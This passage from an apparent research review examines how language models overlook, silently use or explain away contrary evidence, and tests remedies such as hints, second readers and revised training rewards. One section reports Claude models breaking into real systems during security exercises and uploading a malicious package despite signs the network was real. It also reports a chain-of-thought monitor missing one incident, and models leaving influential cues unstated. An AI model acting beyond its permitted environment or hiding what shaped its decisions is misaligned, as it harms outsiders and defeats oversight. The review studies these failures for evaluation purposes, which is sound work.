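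- **Unverbalised adoption rate (UAR):** the share of all answers that match the preference without such a statement.

UAR equals CFR × (1 − VCR). Stating a decision is a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue, so these figures aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' mention rates.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unverbalised adoption by at most 7 points, so they don't seem to omit the cue only when they haven't been told about monitoring.

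Gema and colleagues also checked that the models could read the cues. They gave eleven models each cue on its own, and every model correctly identified the side it favoured more than 80% of the time. This rules out a simple inability to read the cues in those models, but they may still have ignored the cues while answering.

This possibility matters because answers matched the preference in only 43% to 58% of the runs that qualified. Every scenario appears once with each preference, so a model that ignored the cue and took a firm side would match it about half the time. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. If models ignore tool results more often than user messages, more of their matching answers with tool results will be coincidences, and the reasoning behind those answers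 will have no influence from the cue to report. Part of the gap could therefore come from evidence that had no effect rather than evidence that the model used without mentioning it. Comparing a model's answers under opposite preferences would help to distinguish the two.

Silent use would also affect the audit of scientific agents by Ríos-García and colleagues, who looked for written links between tool results and later steps. Gema and colleagues' findings suggest that such links are especially likely to go unwritten.

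### Clues that take written reasoning to use

The hints in most of these studies are easy to use. A model can use "the answer is (A)" without writing anything, so the hint doesn't have to appear in its chain of thought. METR tested hints that a model can't use without working something out.

The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The reader has to find the original length, 11 inches, and add 4 to get the answer, 15. To measure how much reasoning the clues need, the researchers had the model solve each clue on its own, without a chain of thought, and recorded how often it succeeded. They classified a clue as trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a chain of thought if it succeeded at most 1% of the time.

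They combined the clues with difficult math problems that had whole-number answers, using only problems the model had failed in all ten earlier attempts. A lucky guess was very unlikely, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B.

In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may be labelling errors.

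That result relies on a generous definition, under which a trace passes if it works through the clue's arithmetic, even if it gives a false source for the numbers. In METR's illustration, the trace claims that the model saw the multiplication in a dream. Under a stricter definition that requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the traces weren't reliable even for complex clues. The generous definition is often more useful for finding overlooked evidence, because the tester mainly wants to know whether the evidence entered the reasoning.

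Traces were informative even when they failed the strict test. A second model, which saw the problem and the response but not the prompt, predicted whether the answer came from a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't.

The results may somewhat overstate how often models write about the clues they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that pushed models to rely on them. That prompt may also have encouraged the models to write about the clues, although METR reports that the results held up under modest attempts to make models hide their reasoning.

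The result means that when evidence is hard to use, its absence from the trace is a stronger sign that the model overlooked it. An agent that has to predict what a faulty gene would do, as in Gogleva and colleagues' simulated organisms, probably can't do so without writing down some of the steps. If the trace contains no such steps, the agent probably didn't work out the implication. The car-wash question is less clear, because a model may be able to work out where the car would be without writing anything. A tester can check by asking "If the user walks, where is the car?" and allowing no reasoning. If the model answers correctly, a trace that never mentions the car is weak evidence that the model didn't think of it.

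### How training changes what models write

How a model learned to reason seems to affect what it writes. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' tests, the models that almost never mentioned a cue included some fine-tuned on examples of written reasoning. Learning to write out steps was evidently not enough to make those models report what influenced them. The models trained with reinforcement learning came from other developers, though, so how they were trained may not explain the whole difference.

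Models' unmentioned leaning towards "yes" or "no" doesn't come only from training them to please users. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged it in 3.25% of question pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, which had only its initial training on text, and in 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

Training could also make a model write less about evidence without making it notice less. For example, if training penalised reasoning that questions the user's wording, a model could avoid the penalty either by accepting the wording or by no longer writing down its doubts. In the second case, its traces might stop mentioning altered details that it still registers. A fall in mentions between two versions of a model therefore doesn't show that the newer one overlooks more, so the tester has to compare uptake as well.

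### Claude models and the signs of a real network

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The expected answer was that everything they encountered was part of a simulation, and the decisive evidence was the growing number of signs that it wasn't.

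In July, Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to a false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. It pointed out that such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that the target is real. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the most detailed analysis, which concerns Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described the output that way for only about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and didn't discuss the question for 27%.

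Comparing 79% with 1% exaggerates the difference, because the separate copies answered a direct question, while the original run had to raise it unprompted. But if both sets of percentages cover the same outputs, at least 51% of those outputs looked real in isolation and simulated in the run (79 + 72 − 100). The model could evidently interpret these outputs correctly, so inability doesn't explain the difference. A prior expectation might explain it, because the original run's prompt said the exercise was simulated, and the separate copies never saw that prompt.

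Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading a malicious software package to a public repository, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers, but by about the 250th action the rate had fallen to around 15%. The early answers suggest that the model had noticed the evidence, though the question itself mentioned real systems. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%, so what a model reports noticing also depends on who it is told will read its answer.

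Rerunning the model with edited evidence shows whether the evidence changed what it wrote, what it did, or both. Just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of reasoning that said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. They had no detectable effect on how often the model acted outside its permitted environment, which it did in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

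A sensible reasoner would also respond more to a plain statement than to ambiguous signs. That defence is weaker here because the model had often just written that the target might be real, and if it was, outsiders would have been harmed. The reruns started partway through, so the model's earlier actions may have influenced what it did next.

The table places the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth among the four outcomes.

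| Model | What its reasoning said | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Usually explained the signs away, sometimes ignored them | Continued despite stronger signs, but dropped the original route after an explicit statement | Mentioned, not used, with some steps where it did neither |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, later accepted that it was real | Stopped in the original run, but continued in most reruns | Mentioned, but used unreliably |
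| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise | Continued, but attacked less often when given clues that it had no authorisation | Mentioned, not used |

None of the three is clearly a case of overlooked evidence. Mythos 5 comes closest at the steps where it didn't discuss whether the network was real, but the outputs at some of those steps may have contained no evidence either way.

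Anthropic also tested whether monitors that read the chain of thought would have caught the incidents. They caught all but the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

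## Getting models to mention and use contrary evidence

Each remedy acts mainly on one of the four stages at which a model can lose evidence, so whether it works is a clue to the cause. The clue is weak if the remedy also makes the model write more, because extra writing can help for unrelated reasons. Getting models to mention contrary evidence more often is also a poor goal by itself, because Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek R1 usually mentioned the altered conditions in the puzzles they got wrong. A remedy has to make models better at using the evidence they mention, without making their answers to ordinary questions worse.

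### Bringing neglected evidence into the reasoning

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that the problem's wording is deliberate. Jang and colleagues inserted a statement saying so into Qwen3-32B's response, in three versions based on the error patterns they had found. They also tried cutting the model's thinking short at several limits. The table shows percentage accuracy on altered and original problems from two sets, one of which is drawn from competitions.

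| Setting | Competition, altered | Competition, original | Second set, altered | Second set, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Hint 1 | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Hint 2 | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| Hint 3 | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |
| Lowest thinking limit | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Highest thinking limit | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |

The first hint raised scores on the altered problems by 13 and 10 points, with no measurable loss on the originals. Every thinking limit lowered scores on the originals by more than it raised them on the altered problems. Shorter thinking doesn't help every model either, since o4-mini scored 38.5% on the second altered set at high reasoning effort and 26.5% at low effort.

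The scores on altered problems have margins of error of about six to eight points, too wide to rank the three hints. Hint 2 raised accuracy on the altered competition problems by eight points, while the share of runs whose reasoning reflected the conditions stayed at about 76%. If that gain is real, the hint changed how the model used conditions it had already noticed.

Jang and colleagues also propose having the model restate the problem before solving it, though they measured only the hints and the limits. Restating should help a model that skips a condition, and it lets a tester catch a misquotation such as "temporarily infertile" early. It can do little for a model that states the condition correctly but still solves the familiar problem.

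For cues hidden in a story, Cai and colleagues designed a three-step prompt. The model first writes questions about what might have led to each sentence and what might follow from it. It then rereads the story, picks out the sentences that need further inference, and keeps only the questions about those. Finally, it answers the original question with the remaining questions added to the prompt.

Writing questions about every sentence raised accuracy in all ten models tested, by 0.9 to 5.3 points and by three points on average. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and a single worked example each added about 0.3 points on average and made some models less accurate. A three-point gain is small for the work involved, and most of the errors remain.

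One reason may be that finding the cue is only part of the task. When Cai and colleagues stated the hidden cue outright, models still did significantly worse than on questions that drew on one source of information. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that judges each of two events correctly 85% of the time gets both right only about 72% of the time. The rest suggests that models have trouble combining the two, which a prompt for finding cues doesn't address.

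#### A second reader

Shin kept the first model unchanged and added a second to check its write-ups. In 24 cases, GPT-4o-mini described the lung nodule but did not report the second, life-threatening finding. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each write-up with the original case description and asked it to flag any critical finding the write-up had omitted. Claude flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases, but with a sample of this size, the true recovery rate could still be as low as about 86%.

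The second reader was a different model, but its different instructions may have mattered more. GPT-4o-mini reported nearly every such finding when asked for all significant findings, so it might have caught its own omissions in a second pass, though Shin didn't test that.

The remedy requires one extra model run per case, plus the time people spend on false alerts. It works when the input contains the evidence but the task has led the model to leave it out of its reply. The extra run would be less useful if the model had the same strong prior as in the first run, because it could dismiss the same evidence for the same reason.

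Shin also proposes a standard for approving systems that do narrow tasks. A system would have to report hazards it wasn't asked about at a rate that is at least some fixed fraction of the rate it achieves on the same cases under an open instruction.

### Working out what the goal requires

On the car-wash question, the model has to work out the decisive fact. Li and colleagues tried to get models to do this by adding the sentence "List the necessary conditions for the stated goal, then answer" to the prompt. A model that complies should write that the car must be at the car wash, and only then consider the distance.

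In single runs of the whole benchmark, Llama 4 Scout's average score rose from 70.3% to 79.3% and GPT-5.4's from 81.7% to 88.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 0.6 points from 86.0%. Li and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that models have the necessary knowledge but don't bring it up before the obvious cue determines their answer. They acknowledge that the sentence may also work by making models deliberate more. A control prompt asking for an equally long list of something else, such as the facts given in the question, would help separate these explanations.

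An overall gain can also hide a loss on some items. Llama 4 Scout gained the most, but it was also the worst model on the twin items with no hidden requirement, where it tended to choose the cautious option needlessly. Asking for necessary conditions could strengthen that tendency, so anyone adopting the prompt should score the twins separately.

Jo's structured prompt had a larger effect on the car-wash question itself, where Li and colleagues cite an increase from 30% to 85%. But in Jo's follow-up, the benefit shrank when the prompt was part of a product's lengthy standing instructions.

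Neither prompt can help a model that cannot derive the implication. In the simulated organisms, supplying the reading that each fault predicted did help. When a program can calculate what each hypothesis predicts, giving the model those predictions is more promising than asking it to reason harder.

### Letting the conclusion change

#### Offering "the data are insufficient"

An agent that must choose one of four answers cannot report that the data support none of them. Given a data file with the gene TMPRSS2 deleted, Claude Sonnet 5 still chose the expected answer, calling it "a low-confidence extrapolation". When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the model declined to answer from the same file.

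The table shows the effect across the three Claude agents, in percentages of runs or of available credit.

| Data | Chose the new option | Credit for the old answer, before | Credit for the old answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence withdrawn | 57 | 77 | 31 |
| Evidence reversed | 6 | 30 | 21 |

The option more than halved the credit for unsupported answers when the evidence was missing. It helped much less when the evidence was reversed, probably because the reversed data do support an answer, just not the expected one. This suggests that the forced choice caused much of the failure on missing evidence but little of the failure on reversed evidence. Agents still did worst on questions about well-known marker genes, because they reached the expected answer by ruling out the others.

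A grader can undo such a remedy by rewarding the old answer. Zhang and Li's main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did this until they told it that matching the answer key was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must get low scores. It then preferred the runs that followed reversed data in 83% of comparisons, up from 12%. Developers who use a model's verdicts as a training reward should first check that the model prefers such runs, or they may train agents to ignore the data they analyze.

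#### Withdrawing an earlier assumption

A user's correction can also be decisive evidence. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting, and the user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed rollout. The assistant adds the technical causes but keeps the reassuring tone of a board paper. Lin and colleagues call such leftovers from the mistaken assumption *contamination*.

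One study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks that began with an ambiguous request. After the clarification, one version of the prompt included an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero. Those percentages would fit as few as 40 trials per condition, which would make the gain only four successes. Nearly three-quarters of the answers still failed, so leftover assumptions were not the main obstacle.

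Lin and colleagues also compared four policies for handling the ambiguous request in the first place.

| Policy | Committed to the wrong reading (%) | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0 | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3 | 0.82 |
| Ask the user first | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then rebuild from the reply | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Asking the user first kept the model from committing to the wrong reading, but its answers still contained traces of the other reading until it also rebuilt them. Lin and colleagues describe both experiments as small checks on the mechanism and warn against treating a prompt as a general solution. Asking also requires an extra turn from the user, and it helps only with evidence the user can provide.

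Keeping notes can increase contamination. It rose from 0.177 to 0.295 when the model had to maintain a single written summary of the task's current state, though success barely changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that a single summary forces the model to record a guess as if it were settled.

#### Recording rival hypotheses

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, avoid that problem by recording several hypotheses at once, each with its own probability. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol is a set of tools for agents that do research. For each hypothesis, the agent writes down an initial probability and an observation that would test it. From then on, two rules apply:

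- The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. For a calculation or simulation, it must also certify that the result is trustworthy.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve an untestable hypothesis if it gives a reason.

The software never deletes an entry, so a reader can trace each verdict back to the evidence. In one run on crystal structures, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after running tests. A refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and the agent then looked for a different explanation.

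Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that only made and revised plans, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the agent with the protocol usually updated its beliefs after new evidence. Part of this difference comes from the coding method, which counted each tool call that changed a probability as a belief update, even though only one agent had the tool. The study also has no independent measure of whether the conclusions were more accurate.

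In the records, no hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended below 0.5, which is a reason for caution. Many of these hypotheses combined or refined ones that the agent had already tested, so their high priors may have been justified. But Takahara and Mizoguchi allow that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough, and overlooked evidence matters most when the prior is strong.

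Takahara and Mizoguchi also let the agent judge its own evidence, so it could dismiss an unwelcome result as unreliable. They suggest using a separate auditor or programmed checks instead. The protocol also needs a capable model. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses, ran calculations and never attached the results to any of them.

The protocol's main benefit for a tester is that it makes omissions visible. The tester can easily find a result in the register that isn't attached to any hypothesis and ask the agent about it.

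### Weakening the expected answer

Replacing gene names with codes did more than any prompt to make agents follow reversed data, but it has practical limits. The codes have to replace the names everywhere, including in the question and the background text, and even then the models recognised one study from its description. Zhang and Li had to leave out a question that identified its gene only by function, because the codes would have made it unanswerable. An agent could analyse the coded file and record what the data support before seeing the names, and it could still question implausible results afterwards.

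Changing models internally has had mixed results. On ciphers, retraining one layer of Llama 3 worked, although adjusting a single direction in its activations had not. But weakening a model's preference for real words could make its answers worse when the letters it decodes are unreliable, as GPT-4's often were.

When a question includes an image, the model still has access to it when it answers, and in Pan and colleagues' tests the image still shifted the model slightly towards the correct option. A developer could score each option with the real image and with a blank one, then give extra weight to the difference. This would correct an answer only where the written reasoning had favoured the wrong option by a small margin. A weight large enough to overcome larger margins might also overturn correct answers when the model misreads the image.

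#### Training against early confidence

Gai and colleagues changed the reward in reinforcement learning. They interrupt each training response at six points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and make the model answer ten times at each point. The share of correct answers at the six points forms a list c, which they combine with fixed weights:

penalty = η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

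Here η sets the strength of the penalty. The training procedure subtracts the penalty from the response's usual score, so a negative penalty raises the score. With η = 1, the penalty is −0.70 for a response whose accuracy rises evenly from 0 to 1, and zero for a response that is correct at all six points.

A response that is wrong at all six points also has a penalty of zero, so the formula doesn't directly penalize the case that matters most here, in which a model settles on a wrong answer immediately and never changes it. It discourages this indirectly, by rewarding responses that move towards the right answer.

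On a hard version of the arithmetic puzzles, a small Qwen model reached 61.1% accuracy with this reward and 19.1% with ordinary training. The share of responses with a reasoning flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Some of the benefit came from giving partial credit to wrong answers that had been right along the way. When Gai and colleagues applied the new term only to correct responses, the gain was 24 points instead of 42. The gains were smaller on easier puzzles (two points) and science questions (three to six points). The method requires 60 extra short answers for every training response.

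The closest test of contrary evidence involved misleading hints in maths questions. The trained model acknowledged the hint in 22.2% of responses to competition problems, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training, but most responses still didn't mention it. Altered puzzles or reversed data would be a better test of whether models use contrary evidence rather than just mention it.

### False alarms

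A model that looks for contrary evidence may find it where there is none, much as some models became too strict when Yan and colleagues told them to follow the literal wording. A remedy therefore needs testing on cases that contain no contrary evidence. Three of the studies clearly did this.

| Remedy | Cases with nothing to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best hint (Jang and colleagues) | Original problems | No measurable loss |
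| Second reader (Shin) | 24 cases with no second finding | Three false alerts |
| "Insufficient" option (Zhang and Li) | Intact data | Never chosen |

The second reader raised three alerts, and none reported a false emergency. In one, it disputed the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and in the other two, it objected that the write-up had left out reassuring details. Under open instructions, the Claude models reported an added object in 0% to 18% of the images that had none, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. No model did so when asked to count ribs.

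When a problem is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose one case in 100 has a second critical finding, and the reader catches all of them but also raises a false alert in 12.5% of the others. Among 10,000 cases, it would raise 100 true alerts and about 1,240 false ones, so only about one alert in 13 would be true. The 12.5% rate comes from only three false alerts in 24 cases, so the actual rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, and a hospital would need a much larger trial before relying on this figure.

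Cai and colleagues' stories all contain a relevant cue, so we can't tell from their results how often the story prompt would lead a model to give weight to an irrelevant detail. Lin and colleagues' tasks all start with an ambiguous request, so they don't test how often an assistant that asks first would question a clear one.

### Choosing a remedy for a data-analysis agent

Suppose an agent analyses a shop chain's records and reports that a discount raised sales. In those records, sales fell in the branches with the discount and rose in the others, but the report doesn't mention this.

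The first test is to swap the sales figures of the two groups of branches, recalculate the averages to confirm the edit, and run each version 20 times. This shows whether the figures affect the answer. Twenty runs are enough to detect a large effect. A change from 12 answers in 20 to 19 in 20, about the effect of hiding the gene names, would be unlikely to happen by chance (p ≈ 0.02).

If the answer usually matches the figures, the original error was occasional, and adding a second reader or requiring a record of contrary results is a sensible remedy. If the agent reports a rise whichever file it gets, the tester can work through the following checks until they find the problem.

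| Next test | Result | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in the same conversation what happened to sales in each group | Wrong or no answer | Calculate the comparison with a program and put it in the prompt |
| Rename the groups "A" and "B" throughout | The answer now follows the figures | Hide the labels until the agent has recorded its result |
| State what each conclusion predicts for the two groups | The answer now follows the figures | Require these predictions before the agent opens the file |
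| Give the figures to a fresh copy without the earlier draft | The answer now follows the figures | Discard the draft after contrary results and rebuild the report |

If the file contains no branches without the discount, none of these remedies applies, and the agent needs permission to say that it can't answer the question from the data.

The tester should then run the chosen remedy on two more files, one in which the discount clearly raised sales and one in which the groups differ only by chance. If the agent now disputes the first result or finds a decline in the second, the remedy has caused it to report contrary evidence that isn't there.
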